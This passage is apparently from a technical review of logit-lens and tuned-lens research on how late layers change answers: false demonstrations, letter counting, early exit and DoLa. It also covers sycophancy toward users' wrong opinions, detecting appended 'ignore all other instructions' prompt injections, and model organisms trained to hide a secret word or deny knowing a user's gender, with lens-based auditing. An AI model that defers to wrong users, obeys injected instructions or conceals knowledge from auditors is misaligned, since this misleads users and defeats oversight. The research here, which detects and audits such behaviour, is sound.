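Damage is less likely to explain the improvement in GPT-J. Damaging a model could raise its accuracy if it had been scoring below chance, because random answers would score higher. This may have happened on individual datasets. However, GPT-J's average accuracy with false labels is already at chance, so random answers wouldn't raise it by 10 points.

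### Suppressed knowledge or a second step

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model given false demonstrations knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. Another possible explanation is that the model uses the right class to work out the wrong label. If every business article in the prompt is labeled "Science", then "Science" is the natural continuation after another business article. To predict it, the model may first classify the article and then change the label. The right class could then be readable in the middle layers because it is the result of the first step.

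*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) develops this account using false sums. In a prompt such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", the expected answer is 7. All six models tested learned to add the extra one, and they improved with more examples. The expected answer never appeared among the examples in this test, so the models couldn't simply have copied it.

In Gemma-2 9B, the extra 1 was traced to six late heads that attend to the answers of earlier sums. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When the outputs of the six heads were replaced with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model did ordinary addition every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little. Because the new outputs came from a real run, this test largely avoids the problem with setting outputs to zero.

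The heads also contribute different parts of the change. For an input $x$, one raises the score of $x+1$, another lowers that of $x$ and a third lowers that of $x-1$. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads while the model processed a prompt that only asked it to repeat a number, the prediction shifted up by one. The same six heads contribute when the examples shift every multiple-choice answer by one letter, which closely resembles permuted labels. They also help in a letter-shifting cipher and in base-8 addition, where the user wants the usual answer changed. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful may also remove useful abilities.

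Halawi and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler version of this explanation, in which the model learns a new set of labels and ignores what they mean. They replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in the film reviews with "A" and "B". If meaning didn't matter, the readings would have stayed the same, but the middle layers were better than chance only with the sentiment words.

This result shows that the meaning of the labels matters in the middle layers, but a two-step account predicts the same result. Classifying a positive review makes " Positive" readable, while " A" has no connection to the review until the model uses the demonstrations. The control therefore can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from a first step.

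When the labels were letters, accuracy was again lower at the output than in the middle layers, and the researchers count this as overthinking too. But using "B" for positive reviews isn't false. If a model sees 20 positive reviews labelled "B" and gives "B" for the next one, it has learned the task correctly. Its accuracy falls only because the scoring counts "A" as correct.

They tried 15 prompt formats for the film reviews in GPT-J. In ten of them, accuracy with false labels rose and then fell across the layers. All ten use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. Four formats without the effect use "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", or the numbers 0 and 5, and one with "liked" and "hated" gave poor results even with true labels. This also suggests that, for these reviews, the middle layers contain a word that describes the review rather than the answer to the question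 in the prompt. That can't be the full explanation, because stopping GPT-J early also helped on most datasets whose labels are "True" and "False" or "yes" and "no".

Results with randomly assigned labels are harder to explain as the model inferring a relabelling, because there is no consistent change to infer. Random labels still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points compared with true labels, about half the effect of permuted labels, and stopping at an earlier layer still helped. A head that copies labels from similar demonstrations would explain this, since in any one prompt some labels happen to follow a class more often than others. But the results could also reflect a reasonable prediction, because after 40 labels unrelated to the inputs, there is little reason to expect the next one to be correct.

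Some overthinking occurs even with true labels, where copying from the right demonstrations would give the right answer. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improves accuracy on most datasets in all their models, and suggest that predicting ordinary text and classifying inputs may require different things from the last layers. They also report a net benefit from removing late layers or heads in GPT2-XL, but their averages show losses of 0.5 and 0.1 points. With true labels, removing late layers has a small average effect, changing accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.5 points across the three models in the table.

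The correct classification helps false induction heads produce the wrong answer. To attend to the labels that follow plants, a head needs information that "beet" is a plant. This also fits poorly with the idea that late layers ignore the truth. It would be more accurate to say that the middle layers contain the information for the right answer, and that the demonstrations affect which label the late layers attach to it. Saying that the model "knows" the answer adds a claim about belief that these experiments don't test.

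### How fully models follow a relabelling

The same behaviour can count as a failure or a success, depending on how it is scored. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes random labels, where researchers still expect the true answer, from consistently flipped labels, where they count the flipped answer as correct. When flipped answers counted as correct, all the models tested improved as the number of demonstrations grew. Under this scoring, the change is a growing ability to learn an unfamiliar task, though Halawi and colleagues would count it as a growing error.

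Small models may follow flipped labels only partially. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that 51.6% and 52.6% of predictions matched the flipped labels on two sets of film reviews. With two possible labels, that is close to guessing, much like GPT-J's average. No answer can match both the true label and the flipped one, since flipping makes them different, yet the paper treats the absence of such answers as evidence that the models can't learn the new mapping.

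### Evidence from newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how three newer models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, learn labels with no natural meaning, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Its findings support much of the proposed timing. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the hidden state at the label that follows it. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching labels.

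To test this, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class and kept its label. With six demonstrations, this reduced the odds of the expected label by a factor of about 18. Most of the effect passed through the upper-layer keys at the label tokens, which determine where the heads attend. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. The hidden state at the label therefore needs to contain the preceding sentence's class, but this process does not require the model to represent whether the label is correct.

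The effect is also spread over many more heads than the five in GPT-J might suggest. No single head directly changes the answer's log-probability by more than 0.2, which is a factor of about 1.2 in probability. Another two dozen or so late heads make the label the model saw most recently less likely, so late attention doesn't only promote copying. Gao and Gao replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros, and compared the results with those for random heads from the same layers.

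When Gao and Gao used ordinary words as labels, the same kinds of heads carried the influence of the demonstrations, but the influence of the words' meanings came from elsewhere in the model. This suggests that the final answer combines evidence from the demonstrations with the meanings of the label words. The early accuracy in GPT-J could come mostly from those meanings, with the demonstrations gaining influence later. This connection is plausible but unproven, because Gao and Gao worked with different models and didn't set out to test for overthinking.

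*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 lens results. The main task is to decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat. All eight demonstrations in a prompt have the label "cat", and the new input describes a dog. Each of the six models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, was right at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Unlike permuted labels, these labels don't differ between classes, so the models have no mapping to infer.

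In another test, the eight labels were nonsense words drawn from a set of five. The models gave these five words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. A person who had read eight nonsense labels would probably also expect another. The result doesn't rule out copying by false induction heads. Liu argues that these heads can't explain it because there is no single label to copy, but a head that attends to several labels at once would raise the probability of all of them.

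Liu used the logit lens on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, accuracy is close to 100% whether every demonstration is labeled "cat" or the labels are balanced. It then falls to 0% by layer 14 when every label is "cat", and ends at 49% when the labels are balanced. This looks like a much stronger version of the pattern in GPT-J, and by the definition used here, the model overthinks with balanced labels too.

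Liu measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs. If the lens favoured " dog" over " cat" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description, it would also score 100% in both conditions. Liu replies that both conditions use the same lens and the same target word, so any bias cancels out in the comparison. This supports the difference between the conditions, but not the claim that the middle layers contain the right answer. Liu also reversed the roles of the labels and found the same collapse in the final answers. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats in the same prompts would show whether layers 9 to 11 distinguish the two animals.

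Patching confirms that attention carries the influence of the labels. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the 0.44 it has with balanced labels. Patching just four heads produced 88% of the recovery. Setting the heads that most directly favoured "cat" to zero didn't help, and it made the model worse with balanced labels. Liu suggests that other heads take over when these are missing. If so, a failed ablation like the one in GPT-NeoX doesn't show that late attention is irrelevant.

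In Llama-3.2-1B, recovering 89% of the difference took five layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15). Layers 14 and 15 fit the idea that late layers override an earlier answer. Layers 7, 9 and 10 are harder to explain this way, because they come before or during the layers where lens accuracy is nearly perfect. The labels therefore seem to influence the computation before the lens shows any sign of a wrong answer.

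## Other cases in which late layers change the answer, for worse or for better

The strongest overthinking in GPT-J depends on prompts full of false labels. With true labels, removing the late layers made little difference on average. Researchers therefore have to look at prompts without false demonstrations to find out whether late layers make correct answers wrong more generally.

### Miscounted letters

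Language models often miscount the letters in a word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 12 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better. Base Qwen and Gemma models almost always answered "1", while base Llama models spread their answers evenly.

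Linear probes could still recover the right count from the hidden state at the word's last token. They were over 80% accurate in most layers, on words they hadn't seen in training and regardless of whether the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, the probes' accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. So some of the information doesn't reach that position in a form the probes can use, and late layers don't cause that part of the loss.

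Datta and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right count with a logit difference:

$$\Delta = L(\text{right}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\text{wrong}_1) + L(\text{wrong}_2)\big)$$

$L$ is a token's logit, and the two wrong tokens are the most probable wrong ones. The difference can be positive even when the model answers incorrectly. For example, if "2" is right and has a logit of 5, while "1" has 6 and "3" has 3, the difference is 0.5 but the model answers "1".

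Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the right one, averaged over about 100 wrongly answered prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect (about 7.5 points) came from the last MLP. They conclude that these components form a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right count.

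However, the gap can widen without suppression. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 0.02 and the right answer "2" a probability of 0.01, and the final layer gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.3, although "1" stays twice as probable as "2" and the right answer becomes 30 times more probable. The late layers in this example only move probability from other tokens to numbers.

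Qwen often answers "1", so another possible explanation is that the component raises "1" on every prompt. It would then look harmful on the wrongly answered prompts, where the right count is usually 2 or 3, but helpful on words that contain the letter once. Applying the lens to those words as well would show whether the component works against the right answer or simply raises "1".

The researchers tested for causal effects with activation patching. They saved hidden states and component outputs from a run on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and inserted them, one at a time, into a run on "The number of a's in ada is". They scored each insertion by how far it moved the logit difference towards its value in the first run, with 0 for no effect and 1 for full recovery. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B scored between about −0.10 and −0.15, so inserting its output made the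 right count less likely.

This is limited support for suppression. The researchers kept only pairs of prompts where the logit difference in the first run was positive, so the test covers different cases from the lens analysis. They also weighted each score by its size when averaging. If one prompt scores −0.3 and nine others score −0.01, the ordinary average is −0.04, but the weighted average is −0.23. They didn't ablate the late MLPs to see whether the right answers would return. They didn't report accuracy at intermediate layers either, so the study doesn't establish overthinking as defined here.

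The patterns were similar in the larger and the instruction-tuned models. Datta and colleagues take this as evidence that scale and further training don't solve the problem, but their largest model has only 9 billion parameters.

### A user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with around 7 billion parameters each chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Claims of expertise made little difference, but "I believe" led to more agreement than "they believe".

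To see when the preference forms, they applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rescaled the four option logits at each layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Up to layer 10, neither the right answer nor the user's option was clearly ahead, with or without the opinion. The two separated between layers 16 and 19, where the right answer gained if the prompt contained no opinion and the user's option gained if it did. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found Llama's decision layer at about the same depth.

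In Wang and colleagues' plots, the right answer never becomes strongly preferred when the user has given a wrong opinion. The opinion seems to keep the right answer from becoming readable in the first place, although Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge. In GPT-J, by contrast, the middle layers were more accurate than the output.

They also propose a second stage, because the KL divergence between the lens's distributions with and without the opinion rises several layers after the preferences separate. A second stage isn't needed to explain this delay, because the divergence can grow just from the answer letters becoming more probable overall. Suppose A and B have probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 without the opinion, and the opinion reverses them. The KL divergence is only 0.012 bits, because nearly all the probability is on other tokens. If the two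 probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 at a later layer, the same reversal gives 1.2 bits, a hundred times as much.

In their patching experiment, inserting hidden states from runs without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse insertion raised agreement to 47%. However, they patched layer 32, the model's last. The output depends only on the final hidden state, so replacing that state produces the other run's answer no matter where in the network the opinion had its effect. The experiment therefore can't show that sycophancy arises in late layers.

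Patching at every layer is more informative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares two such experiments in a 32-layer model. In the first, researchers inserted states from an ordinary question into a version with the option labels swapped. This had almost no effect until layer 17, where the effect jumped, so the model seems to retrieve the answer's letter from that layer onwards. In the second, they inserted states from the ordinary question into a version with a misleading opinion, and the answer began to recover around layer 12.

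The opinion thus starts to influence the answer about five layers before the model retrieves that answer. The study also finds two separate groups of attention heads, one that carries the opinion and one that retrieves answers. Together with the lens curves from Llama, this suggests that the opinion affects which answer the model retrieves, rather than replacing one already retrieved. A lens applied only to the answer letters would not show this earlier influence.

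Stronger social pressure is easier to see in the lens. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) compares a single user's claim with the verdict of several apparent peers. When the peers' verdict came in a tool's message, the model gave in on at least 98% of the questions, and the lens first showed a lasting effect (the onset) at layer 14 or 16, depending on the wording. The model gave in to the single user's claim on 44% of the questions, but the study lists no onset layer for it. An onset requires a gap above 0.03 for at least three layers in a row, so a missing onset doesn't mean that the claim had no effect.

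### Context against stored facts

A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model has stored, for example by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then beginning the same sentence again. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traces the stored answer and the prompt's answer through every layer and token position in GPT-2. It then attributes the prediction to attention and MLP sub-layers and to individual heads, and intervenes on attention to test the result.

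In the first layers, the prompt's answer has a high logit where the prompt states it, and the stored answer has a high logit at the subject. At the last position, both logits are high only near the end of the network. The two answers therefore seem to arrive late and compete, rather than late layers replacing a correct answer that was already finished. The prompts also begin with the instruction "Redefine", so copying the false statement is arguably what the user wants.

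*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication on Llama 3.1 8B, found that the logits develop differently across layers than in GPT-2. The first 15 layers have almost no effect on either answer's logit, both logits rise slowly until layer 20, and the last layer alone supplies about half of each final logit. Ablating the heads that looked most important also gave reason to doubt that the GPT-2 findings apply to Llama. Either the lens fails to detect Llama's specialised heads, or the model spreads the work over more heads.

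### When the right answer comes late

Late layers can also replace a wrong answer with the right one. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) looks for this in questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people would name Chicago as the capital of Illinois because it's the state's largest city, but the capital is Springfield.

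They tested 18 base models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Falcon-3 families. The capitals task had 42 places whose largest city isn't the capital, and 20 control items such as France, where Marseilles is a less tempting alternative to Paris. At every layer, they used the logit lens to compute

$$d_l = \log p_l(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_l(\text{Chicago})$$

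using the first token of each name. A negative value means that the lens favours Chicago.

In OLMo-2 13B, $d_l$ is negative on average in the middle layers and positive later, so decoding from a middle layer would often give the largest city instead of the capital. This late correction doesn't occur in every model. The largest city scores higher throughout the smallest GPT-2, and the capital scores higher throughout Llama-3.1 405B. On the control items, the right answer scores higher at every layer in all three models.

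Hu and colleagues summarise each trajectory with a "change of mind" score. If $m$ is the lowest value of $d_l$ at any layer and is below zero, the score is

$$\min(0, d_L) - m$$

and otherwise it is zero. If the values are −0.5, −2 and then 1.5 at the output, the score is 2. If the last value is −1.5 instead, the score is still 0.5, although the model ends up with the wrong answer. A positive score therefore doesn't always mean a successful correction. They also record how late the model settles on the right answer.

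Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, including those about capitals and about animals such as whales, which many people might first classify as fish. The change-of-mind score didn't follow this pattern in two reasoning tasks. One tests gender stereotypes with prompts like "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a". In the other, the model judges whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what people believe. Mid-sized models also tended to have higher change-of-mind scores whether or not there was a tempting answer, so the score partly reflects something other than the effect of that answer.

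The control items do not show how the early preference arises. The wrong city is larger than the capital in the main set, but the capital is the larger city in the France example. A readout that favoured more common city names would therefore start with the wrong answer in the main set and the right one in the France example. Comparing " Chicago" and " Springfield" after a prompt about another state would test this. If the middle layers still preferred " Chicago", the preference would have little to do with the capital of Illinois.

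### Comparison with human responses

Hu and colleagues also asked whether the models' trajectories predict how people respond. In one experiment, 56 people typed the capitals while the researchers recorded response times, keystrokes and deletions. In another, 41 people chose between the capital and the tempting city. For the animals, the researchers used existing recordings of 108 people's mouse movements, in which a detour towards the wrong category can indicate indecision.

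They first predicted each human measure from the model's final-layer entropy and its probabilities and rank for the right answer. Then they added one measure of the trajectory, such as the change-of-mind score or the entropy summed over all layers. This often improved the prediction, and it helped too when the entropy, probabilities and rank came from a middle layer. So the trajectory contains some information about human difficulty that a single layer doesn't.

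This doesn't mean that people and models go through the same steps, because the study compares summaries of whole trajectories rather than matching particular layers to particular moments in human thought. A rarely mentioned capital, for example, could be hard for people and models for different reasons. For the capitals, the researchers collected human data only on places with a tempting wrong answer, so we can't tell from those data how much the temptation itself slowed people down. Larger models were better predictors for choosing capitals and judging arguments, but worse for classifying animals.

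### What a late change can mean

A late change of answer can happen for several reasons, and some of them can occur together.

| Type of change | What the late layers do | Possible example | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Lower an answer that the model has already worked out | A right letter count | Ablate the late components and see whether the answer returns |
| Copying | Bring in an answer from the prompt | A false label or a redefined fact | Change the copied text or patch the attention that reads it |
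| Correction | Replace an early guess with a better answer | Springfield after Chicago | Ablate the late components and see whether the guess returns |
| Calibration | Adjust probabilities to match how often answers are right | Less certainty about a family relationship | Compare probabilities with actual frequencies on ordinary text |

The lens alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the right answer's probability falls from two thirds to one third. A late MLP could have lowered the right answer's logit by 1.39, or an attention head could have raised the wrong answer's logit by 1.39. The lens would give the same probabilities either way. These probabilities also don't show whether the earlier right answer influenced later layers.

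Direct logit attribution can identify which component changed the answer, but it isn't always clear whether that component raised one answer or lowered another. Hu and colleagues examined what each layer's update adds to the two answers and found layers that mainly raise one of them, but none that mainly lower one. However, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. An update of +1 for " Springfield" and −3 for " Chicago" seems mainly to lower Chicago, but adding 5 to every logit turns it into +6 and +2, which seems mainly to raise Springfield and gives the same probabilities.

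Calibration can look like suppression if researchers track only probabilities. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and measured how far the right token's logit exceeds the highest logit of any other token. In the 18-layer PaliGemma, the average margin peaks at 10.85 at layer 14 and then partly declines. With only two candidates, a margin of 5 would give the right one a probability above 99%, so a large decline could leave accuracy almost unchanged.

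Calibration can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose a model's evidence makes a count of 2 twice as likely as a count of 1, but the answer 1 is four times as common in ordinary text. Combining the two makes 1 twice as likely as 2. Late layers that made this adjustment would improve accuracy on ordinary text but reduce it on a test where all counts are equally common. Datta and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned to prefer "1" because letters usually occur once in a word. The adjustment in its late layers may therefore be reasonable for the text it was trained on, even when it gives the wrong answer on the test.

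### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Many claims of overthinking are based on comparing the final layer with whichever earlier layer scored highest. This favours the earlier layers even if none of them is really better. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 60%, and researchers test each on 100 questions. The standard error of each layer's score is about 5 points. If the layers made independent errors, the best of the 31 earlier layers would score about 70% on average, while the final layer would average 60%. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar answers, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

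The gain from stopping early that *Overthinking the Truth* reports for GPT-J is too large to be explained by picking the best-scoring layer. Given the standard errors, picking the best of 28 equally good layers would add at most about 3 points, well below the reported gain. Selection could explain the much smaller gains in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX.

The problem gets worse when researchers choose a different layer for each question. *CoRect* (2026) examines 500 questions with conflicting knowledge. In 154 of them, the correct answer appears in the middle layers and disappears later, and in another 128 it stays dominant until the last layer. Together these make up 56% of the questions. But as with the six internal classifiers in the image networks, counting a success at any layer doesn't show how well one fixed layer would do. Counting how often a plausible wrong answer appears and disappears in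 the same way would give a baseline.

Looking only at questions the model finally gets wrong introduces another bias. Suppose a middle layer answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the later layers lose 15 of those right answers but gain 25 others, so the final layer answers 70 correctly. The middle layer was right on 15 of the final layer's 30 errors, which looks like severe overthinking even though the later layers improved accuracy by 10 points. Looking only at questions the model finally gets right creates the opposite bias, making the late layers look purely helpful.

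In a fair test, researchers choose the layer on one set of questions and compare it with the final layer on another. Mann and colleagues followed this procedure for probes that predict whether an answer is right. They used 60% of the data to train the probes, 20% to choose the layer and 20% only once, for the final result. The same split, without the training part, would work for the logit lens. To claim that a layer works across tasks, researchers would also have to choose it on some datasets and test it on others.

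The comparison should count both the answers that late layers spoil and those they correct. In the example with 15 losses and 25 gains, random changes would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. So 100 questions aren't enough to be confident even about a 10-point improvement. The test set should also include questions for each possible right answer, so that a constant bias towards one label isn't mistaken for accuracy.

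Researchers also need to choose which components to ablate on one set of examples and test the ablation on another. For letter counting, they could identify late components that seem harmful on one set of words, then test the model on new words with those components' outputs replaced by their averages. If the components suppress correct counts, accuracy should rise on words that contain the letter two or three times, without falling by as much on words that contain it once.

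## Practical uses of intermediate predictions

Each practical use of intermediate predictions relies on a different assumption about the layers. Early exit relies on the answer no longer changing by some point before the last layer. DoLa, a method for making answers more accurate, relies on late layers still improving the answer. Detectors of abnormal inputs rely on those inputs producing an unusual sequence of predictions across the layers. Auditors who search a model for secrets assume that a middle layer contains readable words that the output leaves out.

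### Stopping early to save time

An early-exit system has to decide, while the model is still running, whether the remaining layers would change the next token. A simple confidence rule compares the two most probable tokens and stops at the first layer $l$ where

$$p_l(\text{first}) - p_l(\text{second}) > \lambda$$

With a threshold $\lambda$ of 0.5, the model would stop when the top two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.15, and continue when they are 0.45 and 0.30. With a lower threshold, the model skips more layers but outputs more wrong tokens.

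The rule is useful only if some tokens settle earlier than others. To check this in Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues measured each question's prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They compared it with the training step after which the model's answer to that question stopped changing. With the tuned lens, answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks they list, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the tasks, including one paraphrase task where it gave −0.34 and the tuned lens gave 0.59.

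This supports the idea that easy questions need fewer layers, but prediction depth is known only after all the layers have run. An early-exit rule has to estimate it from the layers run so far, and even a high-confidence prediction can change in later layers. In the translation experiments with Llama 2, a rule based on confidence would probably have stopped at the English word, before the Chinese word replaced it.

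An untrained logit lens is poorly suited to early exit for two more reasons. Its probabilities can be badly biased, so a threshold of 0.5 may mean something different at each layer. It also takes a lot of computation. The unembedding matrix of the largest GPT-2 has about 80 million entries, while one layer has about 31 million weights, so each reading takes about as much computation as 2.6 layers. Checking after each of the first 24 layers would take as much computation as running 63 layers, and would skip at most 24.

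Training can make intermediate layers better exits. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) trained the layers of T5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, to produce usable predictions. If a token exits at layer 12, the layers above it never compute that token's keys and values, which later tokens may need. Their system therefore copies the token's hidden state from the exit layer to the layers above. They reported speedups of up to three times, with a threshold chosen to keep the output close to the full model's.

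*SpecEE* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that avoids most of the computation needed to check whether the model can stop early. A small draft model first proposes a few likely tokens, and a lightweight predictor then uses only the scores of those tokens to decide whether to stop. On Llama 2 7B, the reported speedups were 2.25 times on a cloud GPU and 2.43 times on a PC, with accuracy close to the full model's.

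Another approach removes the risk to accuracy by treating the early prediction as a draft. The first layers predict several tokens, and the full model checks them together in one pass and replaces any that differ from its own predictions. A wrong early prediction therefore wastes time but doesn't change the answer. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *LayerSkip*, after training the model to work with some layers skipped, and reported speedups of up to 2.16 times on summarisation.

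### Subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses the intermediate predictions to change the answer instead of saving time. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *DoLa* to reduce false statements. If $p_L$ is the final distribution and $p_m$ the distribution at an earlier layer $m$, the score of token $x$ is

$$s(x) = \log p_L(x) - \log p_m(x)$$

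The score rewards tokens whose probability has grown since layer $m$. These invented numbers show the effect after "The capital of Illinois is":

| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Score | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Springfield" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| " Chicago" | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.16 |
| " the" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.06 |

Ordinary decoding would output " Chicago", but DoLa picks " Springfield" because its probability has quadrupled. Without a safeguard, DoLa would also promote nonsense, since a token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has grown a hundredfold and would score higher than either city. DoLa therefore chooses only among tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the highest one.

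For each token it generates, DoLa picks the candidate earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. But a layer's distribution can also differ a lot because the lens decodes it badly. On GPT-Neo, where the logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits, subtracting the lens's output would multiply the relative scores of the tokens the model usually predicts by 16 to 32, even if the later layers had added no knowledge.

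DoLa gives more weight to the direction of change in the late layers than the ordinary output does, whereas the overthinking results suggest giving it less. Suppose a prompt contains false labels, and the probability of the right label falls from 0.6 in a middle layer to 0.5 at the output, while that of the wrong label rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The ordinary output and an early exit at the middle layer would both give the right label. DoLa would pick the wrong one, because it divides each output probability by the middle-layer probability, which gives about 0.83 for the right label and 1.33 for the wrong one.

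Both recommendations can be right, on different prompts. DoLa should help when late layers replace a common but wrong association with a fact, as OLMo-2 13B seems to do when its prediction changes from the largest city to the capital. An earlier exit should help when late attention heads copy errors from the prompt. The trajectory alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the corrected answer and the copied error both appear as a token that rises in the late layers' predictions. Anyone who wants to use either method needs to test it on labelled questions like those the model will be given.

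Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa improved LLaMA models' scores by 12–17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a misconception. The benchmark suits DoLa because the tempting answer is often the more familiar one. A later method, *SLED* (2024), uses the difference between early and final logits to make a smaller adjustment to the output. Its developers reported higher factual accuracy than with DoLa across several model families. Although they were testing their own method, the result suggests that plain subtraction isn't the best use of the earlier layers.

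### Detecting injected instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a text that a model will read. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such attacks leave a recognisable trajectory in the intermediate predictions of Pythia 12B. They took prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks and appended an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

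At each layer, the researchers used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of every possible answer. With four answers and 36 layers, this gave 144 numbers per prompt, which they treated as a single point. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to normal prompts only, so neither detector could rely on memorised examples of attacks. One of them, the local outlier factor, flags a point that lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do.

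The baseline uses the whole hidden state at the middle layer instead of predictions. It measures how far that state lies from the hidden states of normal prompts, adjusting for how much those vary in each direction. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows five of the nine tasks, and its lens columns use the local outlier factor.

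| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens separated the prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge. The baseline is also simpler, since it needs only one layer and no lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because the baseline keeps far more detail from its one layer, while the prediction trajectory shows how the answer develops across all layers.

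The experiment also can't show whether the method detects attacks specifically or any unusual ending to a prompt. Every attacked prompt contains nearly the same sentence, so a search for the word "Ignore" might have detected them just as well. A harder test would append harmless but unfamiliar sentences to some of the normal prompts and vary the wording of the attacks.

Pythia 12B dates from 2023 and was not trained to follow instructions. Current models are often trained to resist injected instructions, and they process web pages and tool outputs rather than short exam questions. Their normal trajectories are therefore probably more varied, which would make outliers harder to recognise. The near-perfect scores on Pythia don't show how well the method would work on these models.

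### Finding a secret word

Auditors can use the lens more directly, to read information that a model represents but leaves out of its output. To measure how well this works, researchers train a model to hide a fact the researchers already know. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of language model to conceal information. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but refuses to name it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing the instruction. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The first and third are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the second is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

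A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one prompt, the reply and the output of one tool, and then guessed the secret. When the tool was the logit lens, the output was the most probable tokens from one middle layer at selected positions. To find the user's gender, for instance, the researchers decoded the hidden states at words such as "my" in the user's question.

On ordinary prompts, tokens from the lens clearly raised the auditor's success in most settings. Tokens taken in the same way from the original, untrained model didn't help, except with the encoded instructions, which Llama could already partly decode. The auditor was therefore probably not just benefiting from extra words related to the topic.

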